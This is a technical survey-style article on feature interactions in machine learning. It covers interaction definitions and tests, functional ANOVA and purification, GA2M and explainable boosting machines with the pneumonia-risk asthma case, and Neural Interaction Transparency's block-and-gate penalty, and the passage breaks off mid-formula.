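# Restricting feature interactions during training, compared with analysing them afterwards

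## What a feature interaction is and what it means to disentangle one

In statistics and machine learning, a feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more inputs on a model's output that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. The inputs, called features, might be a patient's age and blood pressure or the words of a film review. When features interact, the effect of one depends on the value of another. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give pairs of words from film reviews as an example. "Good" signals a favourable review and "bad" an unfavourable one, but "not" in front of either reverses the signal. A model that adds up a fixed score for each word cannot represent this, because "not" would need a negative score to reverse "good" and a positive score to reverse "bad".

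The idea of a feature interaction comes from agriculture. In 1925 the statistician Ronald Fisher published work on the analysis of variance, which can test whether two factors act jointly on a crop. His work built on decades of field records from the Rothamsted Experimental Station in England. In 1949 John Tukey identified non-additivity as the mark of an interaction. According to *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Enouen and Liu, 2026), experimenters of that period often ignored joint effects of three or more factors, or assumed they were zero, to limit the number of expensive trials. Neural networks fit joint effects among any number of features without anyone specifying them, so the difficulty is now finding out which features the network has combined.

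### The definition and a test for it

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, use the standard formal definition. Take a function $f$ of several features and a set $I$ of at least two of them. The features in $I$ interact if it is impossible to write

$$f(x) = \sum_{i \in I} f_i(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ stands for all features except $x_i$. For a pair, the question is whether $f$ splits into one part without $x_1$ and another part without $x_2$. The number of features in $I$ is the order of the interaction. Multiplication is the most familiar way for features to interact, but $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$ contains an interaction as well, since no curve in $x_1$ plus a curve in $x_2$ equals it.

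If three features form an interaction of order three, every pair among them also interacts. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ did not interact, $f$ would be the sum of a part without $x_1$ and a part without $x_2$. Adding zero as the part without $x_3$ would then give the sum that rules out an interaction of all three. In the function $x_1x_2 + \sin(x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$, an example from Tsang, Cheng and Liu, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ form an interaction of order three and therefore also interact in pairs. $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a separate pair, but $x_1$ and $x_3$ do not interact, even though both interact with $x_2$.

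For smooth functions there is a convenient test. According to Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, two numeric features interact if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

The derivative with respect to $x_j$ is the rate at which the output changes with $x_j$. Differentiating again with respect to $x_k$ shows whether that rate depends on $x_k$. Squaring this second derivative before averaging keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. Interactions among three features use the third derivative, taken once in each feature, and larger sets follow the same pattern.

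*Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (Tsang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses $y = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ as its smallest test case, with each feature drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. Differentiating that with respect to $x_2$ gives 1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. Differentiating it with respect to $x_3$ instead gives 0, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ do not. Of the six possible pairs, only $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ interact. Every third derivative is zero, so the function has no higher-order interactions even though it depends on four features.

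Unfortunately the derivative test fails for the most common kind of neural network. Its units apply the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, and the resulting function is piecewise linear: flat facets that meet at creases. On each facet the mixed derivative is zero, whatever the features do jointly, because the interaction sits entirely in the creases. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, therefore compares four points at a distance from each other instead of taking a derivative at one. With two features that each take two values, the quantity is

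$$f(a,b) - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a',b').$$

This difference is zero for any additive function, because each single-feature term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and the values 1 and −1, it is $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$, so it detects the interaction even though the mixed derivative is zero almost everywhere. With more features, Di Cecco swaps one feature between two data points and keeps the others fixed. Swapping $x_1$ in the example function gives $(x_1 - \tilde{x}_1)(x_2 - \tilde{x}_2)$, where the tilde marks the second point. The product $x_3x_4$ cancels. If the features can take every combination of their values, a function is additive exactly when this difference is zero for every feature and every pair of points.

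For every test of this sort, it matters whether the function being tested is the true relation in the data or the one a trained model computes, because a model can predict well and still contain interactions that the true relation lacks. Friedman and Popescu attribute many of these to correlated features. If $x_2$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$, for instance, a model can fit $x_1^2$ using the product $x_1x_2$, and its predictions on similar data will barely differ.

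### Additive models and the functional ANOVA

The simplest way to have no interactions is to leave no room for them. An additive model, usually called a GAM (generalized additive model), has the form

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Each $f_i$ is a shape function, which may bend in any way and which one can plot as a curve. When the outcome is a yes or a no, the sum normally gives the log-odds of a yes, and it is on that scale that the features do not interact; the probability itself is a curved function of the sum. A GA2M adds functions for a chosen set $P$ of pairs:

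$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A pair's function still fits on a page, as a heatmap. Continuing in the same way to triples and beyond, one arrives at a sum with a term for every set of features,

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\}} f_S(x_S),$$

and this form can represent any function of $p$ features. It also grows very quickly. Eight features give 256 sets, of which 28 are pairs. Forty features give 780 pairs and more than a trillion sets.

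Limiting a model to pairwise interactions keeps it easy to understand but can make it less accurate. Friedman (2024) points out in *Function Trees* that the model's plots can also mislead if the true function contains strong higher-order interactions, because the real shape of a plotted effect then depends on features that the plot leaves out.

A second problem with reading such plots is that the terms of the sum are not unique. For example, one can write the product $x_1x_2$ as $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - x_1 - x_2 - 1$. Both versions make identical predictions, but a reader of the first would conclude that neither feature has an effect of its own, while a reader of the second would see a falling line for each feature. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, make the same point with two yes/no features. The logical operations AND and OR look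 like different kinds of interaction. But after moving everything possible into the constant and the single-feature effects, both leave the same interaction, that of "exactly one of the two" (XOR), with equal strength and opposite signs.

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance applied to functions) settles which version to use. It keeps the sum over all feature sets and requires each term to average to zero over each of its own features. In the form of the theorem in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025), the condition is

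$$\int f_S(x_S)\, d\mu_j(x_j) = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \in S,$$

with $\mu_j$ the distribution of feature $j$. Only one set of terms satisfies it. The constant becomes the average output, a single-feature term holds what that feature adds on average, and a pair's term holds only what the smaller terms cannot express. For features uniform between −1 and 1, $x_1x_2$ passes as it stands, while $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)$ does not, because its average over $x_2$ is $x_1 + 1$. Lengerich and colleagues use the name purification for moving such leftovers down into the smaller terms.

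The answer depends on the data distribution. If the same two features run from 0 to 1 instead, the decomposition of $x_1x_2$ becomes

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right),$$

and each feature now has an effect of its own. Whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact does not change; how much of their influence counts as interaction does. Correlated features complicate things further. With independent features the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the whole function. For dependent features, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, work with a weaker condition, under which each term is uncorrelated only with functions of smaller subsets of its own features. The decomposition is still unique provided that the joint density stays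 away from zero, which means roughly that every combination of feature values can occur. Real data often violate this (few people are both very tall and very light).

Leaving out a needed interaction increases a model's prediction error, for which two measures are standard. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and true value (lower is better). A model that always predicts the mean has an RMSE equal to the target's standard deviation, which is 1 if the target has been rescaled to unit variance. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is used for yes/no outcomes. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. On $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, forbidding pairs increases the error as much as possible,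 because each product averages to zero over either of its features. The best additive model is therefore the constant 0, which ignores the features and has an RMSE of about 0.47. A GA2M that contains the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ can reach an RMSE of zero.

### Two meanings of "disentangled"

A neural network could represent this function with some hidden units for $x_1$ and $x_2$, others for $x_3$ and $x_4$, and an addition at the end, but it usually mixes all four features in the same units. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, and training almost never sets a weight to exactly zero. Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove that interacting features must meet at some common hidden unit, but this helps little in finding the interactions of an ordinary network, because all of its features meet at common units.

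Mixing need not harm the output, which is why training does not remove it. Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that hidden units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Then

$$x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)^2 + \tfrac14(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)^2 - \tfrac12\left(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2\right).$$

The first two squares each combine all four features. When expanded, one contains $+\tfrac12 x_1x_3$ and the other $-\tfrac12 x_1x_3$, which cancel. So the output has no interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, although two of the units that produce it do. An ordinary training loss depends only on the output, so it cannot distinguish this solution from the tidy one. Someone who inspects the units one at a time will find interactions that the network as a whole does not have.

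Tsang, Liu and colleagues call this entangling. They say a hidden unit captures a set of features if paths of nonzero weights lead from each feature in the set to the unit, and from the unit to the output. The unit entangles interactions if the set it captures contains two different true interactions and is larger than either, as $\{1,2,3,4\}$ is here. When they trained ordinary networks on the example function, nearly all the second-layer units that captured either pair entangled the two pairs. A predictor is disentangled in this sense when each of its parts models one interaction or a single feature, and the parts are combined only by addition.

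In much of the literature on image models, "disentangled" has a different meaning. Such a model often generates a picture from a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the code is disentangled if each number stands for one underlying factor of variation, such as an object's position, size or colour. A model with a disentangled code can still have feature interactions. For example, a model might draw a white disc on a black background from three numbers, which set the disc's horizontal position, vertical position and radius. The code is disentangled because each number controls one factor. But the brightness of a given pixel depends on whether the disc covers it, which is a joint effect of all three numbers and therefore an interaction of order three. Conversely, a GAM for house prices has no interactions, but each of its features may still mix several of the factors that drive prices.

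There are two broad strategies for predictors that mix their features. The first restricts interactions during training. The designer builds the network from separate parts that each receive only a few features, or adds a penalty on interactions to the training loss, so that the finished model is a sum of low-order functions or close to one. The second is post-hoc interaction analysis, in which the network trains without these restrictions and the analyst then measures the finished model's interactions without changing it, either by varying its inputs and recording the outputs or by examining its weights and derivatives. Enouen and Liu note that specialists often reserve "interpretability" for models that are transparent by construction and "explainability" for post-hoc accounts of opaque ones, though the words are nearly synonyms in ordinary language. Di Cecco's four-point difference can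 be used in either strategy, as a training penalty that pushes interactions towards zero or as a measure of the interactions in a finished network.

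## Additive models with selected pairs: predicting pneumonia deaths

A GA2M is an additive model that also lets chosen pairs of features act jointly. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* for problems with up to thousands of features. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used it to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Their data had 46 features, which form 1,035 possible pairs. A GA2M could include every pair, but no doctor would read a heatmap for each, so much of the work in building a GA2M goes into choosing the pairs.

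### Fitting the functions and choosing the pairs

Lou and colleagues fit the model in two stages. They first fit the single-feature functions alone. Then they hold those functions fixed, rank all pairs with a quick test called FAST, and fit functions of the top $K$ pairs to the residuals (observed values minus predictions). This replaces most of a greedy procedure they also describe, which fits the best additive model, fits a function of each possible pair to its residuals, adds the pair that reduces the error most, refits the whole model and repeats. The greedy procedure is impractical with many features, because a thousand features have about half a million pairs.

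The functions come from gradient boosting, which builds a function out of many small corrections. Each step takes one feature, say age, and finds the cut, such as above or below 66, that best separates high residuals from low ones. On each side of the cut, it then adds a fraction of the average current residual to the function for age. The next step does the same for the next feature, and the procedure cycles through the features many times. All the corrections for age depend only on age, so they add up to one step-shaped curve. Ordinary boosted trees can model interactions because a single tree can cut on age and then on blood pressure.

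FAST scores a pair by placing one cut on each of its two features, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predicting the average residual in each quadrant. It tries all positions of the two cuts and keeps the best. If $R_k$ is the residual of data point $k$, $t_r$ the sum of the residuals in quadrant $r$ and $w_r$ the number of points there, the squared error of this crude predictor is

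$$\sum_k R_k^2 - \sum_{r=1}^{4} \frac{t_r^2}{w_r}.$$

The first sum is the same for every pair, so only the second affects the ranking. Running totals give $t_r$ and $w_r$ for one quadrant for any position of the cuts, and subtraction gives them for the other three. With $N$ data points and $b$ bins per feature, scoring a pair takes on the order of $N + b^2$ operations.

In the earlier example $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, the best additive model is the constant 0, so the residual is the target itself, with a mean square of $2/9$, or about 0.222. For the pair $\{1,2\}$ the best cuts are at zero. The quadrant averages are then $+\tfrac14$ where the signs agree and $-\tfrac14$ where they differ, which lowers the mean squared error by $\tfrac1{16}$, to about 0.160. For $\{1,3\}$ every quadrant average is zero and the error does not change. The four quadrants capture only a little over half the variance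 of $x_1x_2$, but that is enough to rank the pairs. An interaction that changes sign many times across the plane can average out to almost nothing in each quadrant, so the ranking may miss it.

The test also relies on the first stage to remove the effects of individual features. Four quadrant averages can fit the effect of one feature just as well as a joint effect, so running FAST on the raw target would make every pair containing a strong feature look like an interaction.

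Lou and colleagues tested FAST on an artificial function with ten features and 11 interacting pairs, using 10,000 data points. FAST ranked ten of the true pairs at the top and the eleventh below a false one. Grove, a more careful method that trains models with and without each interaction and compares their errors, found all 11 but took almost a week. FAST took about ten seconds, most of it spent fitting the additive model. With more features, FAST needs far more data. On random functions of 100 features with 1,000 interactions, it needed at least a million samples to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one.

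Correlated features can mislead FAST too, because it evaluates each pair separately. When Lou and colleagues gave $x_6$ a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$, which truly interacts with $x_2$, FAST also flagged the false pair $\{2,6\}$. But the false pair's function shrank quickly as boosting fitted all the flagged pairs together, and its low weight showed that the pair was spurious.

On ten real datasets, the GA2M closed most of the accuracy gap between a GAM and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and doesn't restrict interactions. With the GAM's error set to 1 on each dataset, the GA2M's error averaged 0.84 on the regression problems and the forest's 0.83; on the classification problems the averages were 0.81 and 0.79. The gain from adding pairs varied widely between datasets. The error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6% in recognising printed letters (the forest reached 6.2%), but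 only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a particle physics dataset.

Not all of these models were readable, though. For each of the five datasets with the most features, Lou and colleagues included 1,000 pairs. One of these datasets, a telecommunications problem called Pole, has only slightly more than 1,100 possible pairs. On Pole, 1,000 randomly chosen pairs did nearly as well as the 1,000 that FAST ranked highest, with an RMSE of 11.4 compared with 10.6. The GAM, which used no pairs, had an RMSE of 21.6. The results are therefore good evidence that functions of one or two features can predict about as well as unrestricted models, but weaker evidence that a few heatmaps are enough to do so.

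### Explainable boosting machines

Most people who fit a GA2M today use the explainable boosting machine (EBM). In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation as part of an open-source Python package from Microsoft. The EBM uses a very low learning rate, so each correction adds only a small fraction of the average residual. No feature can therefore absorb an effect before the others in the cycle are updated, and the order of the features hardly matters. The package also repeats the fit on several random samples of the data and averages the resulting functions (bagging). The error bars on each plot show the spread between the repeats.

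After training, every function is a lookup table. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per term, adds them and, for a yes/no outcome, converts the sum from log-odds to a probability. The same numbers explain the prediction exactly, since they are what the program added. (A neural network can replace the trees as the source of each function.)

InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* gives the current defaults for regression. The number of pairs is 0.9 times the number of features, so ten features get nine pairs, and there are 16 repeats. A single feature may have up to 1,024 bins, but each feature in a heatmap has at most 64. Since February 2024, the package has also mixed the regular cycle with greedy steps by default, which go to the feature that currently helps most. According to the page, this can improve accuracy but may change the plotted functions. An analyst who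 refits an old model with a newer version can therefore get different curves from the same data, and should check the settings before looking for a real-world cause.

### The pneumonia study

The pneumonia data come from a mid-1990s project that compared machine learning methods for predicting a patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one of the project's datasets they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model whose functions are all straight lines. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

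The reason was that another method in the project, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule from one dataset that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients overall. But a model used to decide whom to admit needs to predict what would happen without that care, and without it asthmatics are at much higher risk.

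The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they could not find out which other patterns of the same kind the networks contained. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

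For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of these datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The features include medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. Cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out parts of the training data, selected ten of the 1,035 pairs, so the model has 56 plots. The study also covers a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. These were the AUCs:

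| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost (unrestricted boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest (unrestricted) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M and the GAM had slightly higher AUCs than the other models for pneumonia. If the test patients died at the same rate as the rest, the test set contains about 470 deaths, and the standard error of a single AUC is roughly 0.01. The order of the top few models could therefore easily change with a different test set. The restriction seems to have caused no visible loss in AUC here.

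The table does not include neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them close to the GA2M. The talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the AAAS, an American scientific society, describes the additive model as equal to the best of these networks.

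The ten pairs add only 0.003 to the AUC. The flexible curves seem to contribute more. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the raw values of the continuous features with the ranges medical experts had defined for the logistic regression, the GA2M's AUC dropped by about 0.01.

The old asthma pattern appeared in the model's second plot, with a negative score for patients who have asthma. Scores are on the log-odds scale, so correcting one takes simple arithmetic. Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 for a patient whose other terms and constant add up to −2.2. The model predicts a 7.6% risk of death. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the prediction to 10%, and redrawing it at +0.3 raises it to 13%. The other 55 plots do not change. In InterpretML, the functions `remove_terms` and `scale` delete a term or multiply it by a constant.

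The right value for the redrawn term has to come from medical knowledge, because the records contain almost no information about asthmatics who went without intensive care. Test accuracy also can't show whether the repair has worked. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a correct repair would probably lower the measured AUC.

Deleting a term is also different from dropping the feature and retraining. Caruana and colleagues point out that retraining changes the remaining plots, because correlated features take over part of the missing feature's effect. Here, a feature such as wheezing could bring back some of the asthma pattern. If a feature also appears in a heatmap, someone has to check that term separately. InterpretML includes a similar warning about `monotonize`, a function that forces a curve to only rise or only fall, because it doesn't change the heatmaps.

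The other plots showed more problems, some of which had gone unnoticed in the 1990s project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the dataset contained no heart rates in that range. For 91% of the patients, the recorded value was 0, which meant "normal or not measured". The heatmap for age and cancer showed the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, whereas for patients without cancer the risk rose with age. Caruana and colleagues suspect that this reflects a difference between childhood and adult cancers.

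The readmission model is harder to inspect as a whole because it has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues instead took three patients, sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's score, and discussed the top six. This explains individual predictions well enough, but a mistake like the asthma one could still go unnoticed in a term that nobody looked at.

### The same predictions with different plots

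Anyone who reads or edits the plot for a single feature has to assume that it shows everything the model does with that feature alone. The GA2M formula does not guarantee this, because a heatmap can also contain effects of its individual features. Fitting the single-feature functions first reduces the problem by leaving less for the pairs to fit, but Lengerich and colleagues found that it does not remove it. In a GA2M predicting deaths in intensive care, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed considerably after they moved its individual effect out of the heatmaps, while the curve for age barely changed.

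Caruana and colleagues centre each term so that its average over the training data is zero. This fixes the model's constant, but not how effects are divided between single-feature terms and pair terms. Purification adds the requirement that every row and column of a heatmap average to zero, weighted by how often each cell occurs.

The smallest example is $f = x_1x_2$, where the two features are independent and each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model stores the whole function in the heatmap, which is then 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 elsewhere.

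Start with the two rows, one for each value of $x_1$. The row for $x_1 = 0$ averages 0 and needs no change. The row for $x_1 = 1$ averages $p$, so purification subtracts $p$ from both of its cells and adds it to the function of $x_1$ at 1. Next come the columns. The column for $x_2 = 0$ now contains 0 and $-p$, and its average is $-p^2$. The column for $x_2 = 1$ contains 0 and $1-p$, with an average of $p(1-p)$. Both averages move to the function of $x_2$. In the last step, the average of the $x_1$ function, $p^2$, moves to the constant. The result is

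$$x_1x_2 = p^2 + p(x_1 - p) + p(x_2 - p) + (x_1 - p)(x_2 - p).$$

The last product is the pure pair effect, and at $(1,1)$ it equals $(1-p)^2$. If each feature is 1 half the time, this is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If each is 1 in 90% of cases, it is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The whole heatmap changes with $p$:

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | $f$ | Cases, $p = 0.5$ | Pure pair effect, $p = 0.5$ | Cases, $p = 0.9$ | Pure pair effect, $p = 0.9$ |
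|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 1% | 0.81 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 25% | −0.25 | 9% | −0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 25% | −0.25 | 9% | −0.09 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 81% | 0.01 |

In the 90% case the strongest colour is at $(0,0)$, where the function is zero and only 1% of the data lies. The heatmap shows a correction to the sum of the other terms, not the model's output. At $(0,0)$ the constant is 0.81 and each single-feature function contributes −0.81, so they sum to −0.81, and the pair effect of +0.81 brings the total to zero. At $(1,1)$ the constant and the two single-feature functions already give $0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99$, so the pair effect is only 0.01.

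So the value in one cell is a poor measure of how strongly two features interact. The four-point difference that Di Cecco uses is 1 for the original function and both purified heatmaps, but the interaction's share of the function's variance falls from a third when $p$ is 0.5 to about 5% when $p$ is 0.9. To read a purified heatmap properly, one also needs the single-feature curves and the number of cases in each cell.

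One pass over the rows and columns was enough here because the features are independent. With correlated features, adjusting the columns can mean the rows need adjusting again, so the algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues repeats the two steps, which leave the predictions unchanged, until nothing is left to move. They prove that the amount left to move shrinks by at least half with each iteration, and in their experiments most of it was gone after the first.

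The choice of weights can matter more than the algorithm. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The sizes of the single-feature effects, and occasionally their signs, depended on the distribution used for purification. They argue for using the true distribution of the data, which an analyst can only estimate. If a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere and purifies it on its own patients, the plots may differ from the original ones even though every prediction is the same.

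An unpurified heatmap can be misleading. In a model of Californian house prices made of two-level boosted trees, the heatmap for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. High prices in Los Angeles and San Francisco had raised the values along each city's latitude and longitude, and these bands crossed at sea. Purification moved the bands into the two single-feature curves, so the heatmap no longer showed expensive property in the ocean.

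Purified curves are sometimes more jagged than the originals because they include roughness that was hidden in the heatmaps. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that tree-based models fit their pair functions too loosely, and that smoothing those functions might improve accuracy.

### Maintenance and use in 2025 and 2026

InterpretML remains under active development. Piwheels' *interpret-core* page lists thirteen releases of the core Python package from 2025 and four more up to 17 March 2026. The notes relayed in NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) list support for Python 3.14 and faster predictions, especially for single cases. Jenkins, Nori and colleagues also provide an R version, *interpret* (2026), which they updated in March. According to InterpretML's project page, an EBM can train on 100 million samples in several hours.

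Recent applications are far from medicine. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) uses EBMs to predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, and *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) applies them in experimental physics. *Economic Complexity as a Determinant of Regional Human Development in Brazil* (2026) compares models with 0, 5, 10 and 15 pairs and chooses among them by cross-validation, so the chosen model may have no interactions.

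Some current research aims to calculate error bars without bagging, which requires fitting the model many times. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, replace the usual sum of trees with a moving average. Boosting then converges to a form of regression with known statistical behaviour, which lets them calculate the uncertainty of each curve without refitting. If the true function is additive and its curves are nowhere too steep, the mean squared error is of order $p\,n^{-2/3}$ for $p$ features and $n$ data points. Eight times as much data therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. Adding features increases the error but doesn't slow the rate at which it falls with more data.

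Tight error bars would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the pattern in the records was real. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses EBMs to control wind farms, describes a related difficulty with models that include every single-feature effect and the pairs that FAST ranks highest. These models are transparent and accurate, but an expert may still be unable to justify their explanations.

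## Neural Interaction Transparency: a penalty on interaction order

Building a GA2M involves ranking pairs of features with a separate test, then fitting functions for the best pairs. Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT), which Tsang and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead selects interactions by gradient descent. It trains a single neural network with a penalty on the number of features that each part of the network uses. The finished network is an additive model with interactions of order at most $K$, which the analyst chooses and which need not be 2.

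### Where ordinary networks mix their features

Tsang, Cheng and Liu had already found that a network's first-layer weights reveal its interactions rather well, provided that training penalises large weights. If such a penalty also kept separate interactions apart in the deeper layers, no special method would be necessary. Tsang and colleagues tested this on the function $y = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. They generated 30,000 data points, split them equally into training, validation and test sets, and ran ten trials with networks with four hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. They compared L1 regularisation (which adds the absolute size of every weight to the loss), L2 regularisation (which adds the squares) and training with neither.

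They counted the units in the first two hidden layers that entangled the two pairs, meaning units connected to all four features by paths of nonzero weights. Before each count, they set every weight below a threshold to zero, using thresholds between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-1}$. They ignored units that captured neither pair.

In the first layer, both L1 and L2 largely kept the pairs in separate units. In the second layer, nearly all the units that captured one pair also captured the other. This was true at every threshold, so a few negligible weights can't explain it.

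Second-layer units are probably harder to keep clean because they have more connections. A first-layer unit has four incoming weights and stays clean if the two from the other pair go to zero. A second-layer unit has 100, and it stays clean only if the weights from every first-layer unit that handles the other pair go to zero. L1 and L2 penalize each weight separately, so the penalty is no lower when the zeros line up in this way.

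### Blocks, gates and the penalty

NIT's architecture makes the zeros line up. It divides the units of the first hidden layer into $B$ groups of equal size. Each group feeds its own small network, called a block, and the blocks' outputs are summed to give the final output. No connections run between blocks above the first layer, so a block can depend only on features that enter through its own first-layer units. Every feature enters every block at the start of training, and training must then remove most of them from each block.

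The gate $G_{ij}$ multiplies all the weights from feature $j$ to the first-layer units of block $i$, so a gate of 0 removes the feature from the block and a gate of 1 leaves it in. With 15 features and 20 blocks, there are 300 gates.

Penalising the number of open gates is a form of L0 regularisation, which counts nonzero values instead of adding up their sizes. A count changes in jumps, so its gradient can't guide training. Tsang and colleagues use a solution by Louizos, Welling and Kingma, who make each gate a random number that is usually close to 0 or 1 and can be exactly 0. Training adjusts the gate's distribution, which can change smoothly.

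The estimated interaction order of a block is the sum of its gates,

$$\hat k_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} G_{ij},$$

which is close to the number of features that enter it. The penalty, which training adds to the prediction error, is

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \max\left\{\left(\max_i \hat k_i\right) - K,\; 0\right\} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{\tilde B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \hat k_i,$$

where $\tilde B$ is the number of blocks that still use at least one feature. The part before the plus sign is a cap: it is zero unless the largest block exceeds $K$. The part after it is the average order of the active blocks, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly training favours small blocks.

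Suppose three blocks have orders 2, 3 and 0, and $K = 2$. The largest block exceeds the limit by one, so the cap contributes 1. Two blocks are active, and their average order is $(2+3)/2 = 2.5$, so the penalty is $1 + 2.5\lambda$. Closing one gate in the order-3 block lowers the penalty by $1 + 0.5\lambda$, to $2\lambda$. Closing one in the order-2 block lowers it by only $0.5\lambda$, because the cap depends only on the largest block. Whether a gate closes depends on how much the prediction error rises without that feature.

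For $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ and $K = 2$, the penalty is $2 + 4\lambda$ for a single block that takes all four features and $2\lambda$ for two blocks with one pair each. Both can represent the function exactly, so an ordinary loss has no preference between them, but the penalty favors the two blocks.

Because the penalty averages over active blocks, adding a block can lower it. If a model has two blocks of order 2, adding a block with a single feature lowers the average from 2 to about 1.67. Gradient descent does not encourage such additions, however, because $\tilde B$ is a count and contributes no gradient. The penalty instead pushes every gate down equally, with gradient $\lambda/\tilde B$.

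The analyst has to fix the number of blocks in advance, and can choose a large number and let the penalty empty the spare blocks, or a small number so that there is less to read. Two blocks can learn the same pair of features, or one can learn part of what another has learned. Tsang and colleagues suggest merging such blocks afterwards, which is easy because the model only adds their outputs together.

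### Training in two phases

In the first phase the network trains with the full penalty until the highest order is at most $K$ and has stopped changing. In the second phase the penalty is zero and the gates stay fixed as a mask that blocks the excluded features. Tsang and colleagues also reset the remaining weights to new random values between the phases, in case the first phase had left them in a poor local minimum.

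The mask gives a stronger guarantee than the penalty alone, which only discourages large blocks. Once the mask is in place, a block with two open gates cannot depend on a third feature, however its weights change later.

Tsang and colleagues then returned to $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with a NIT network of the same overall size as the ordinary ones. The NIT network kept the two pairs separate at every threshold. Its RMSE of 0.0013 was about as good as the ordinary network's, as one would expect for a function that is a sum of two pairs.

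They also tried a version without blocks, in which every weight in every layer has its own gate. To find out which features reach a unit, one multiplies the gate matrices of successive layers, because each entry of the product counts the open paths from one feature to one unit. The estimated order of unit $i$ in the last hidden layer is then

$$\hat k_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \left[\sigma\!\left(G^{(L)} G^{(L-1)} \cdots G^{(1)}\right)\right]_{ij}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{z}{c + |z|},$$

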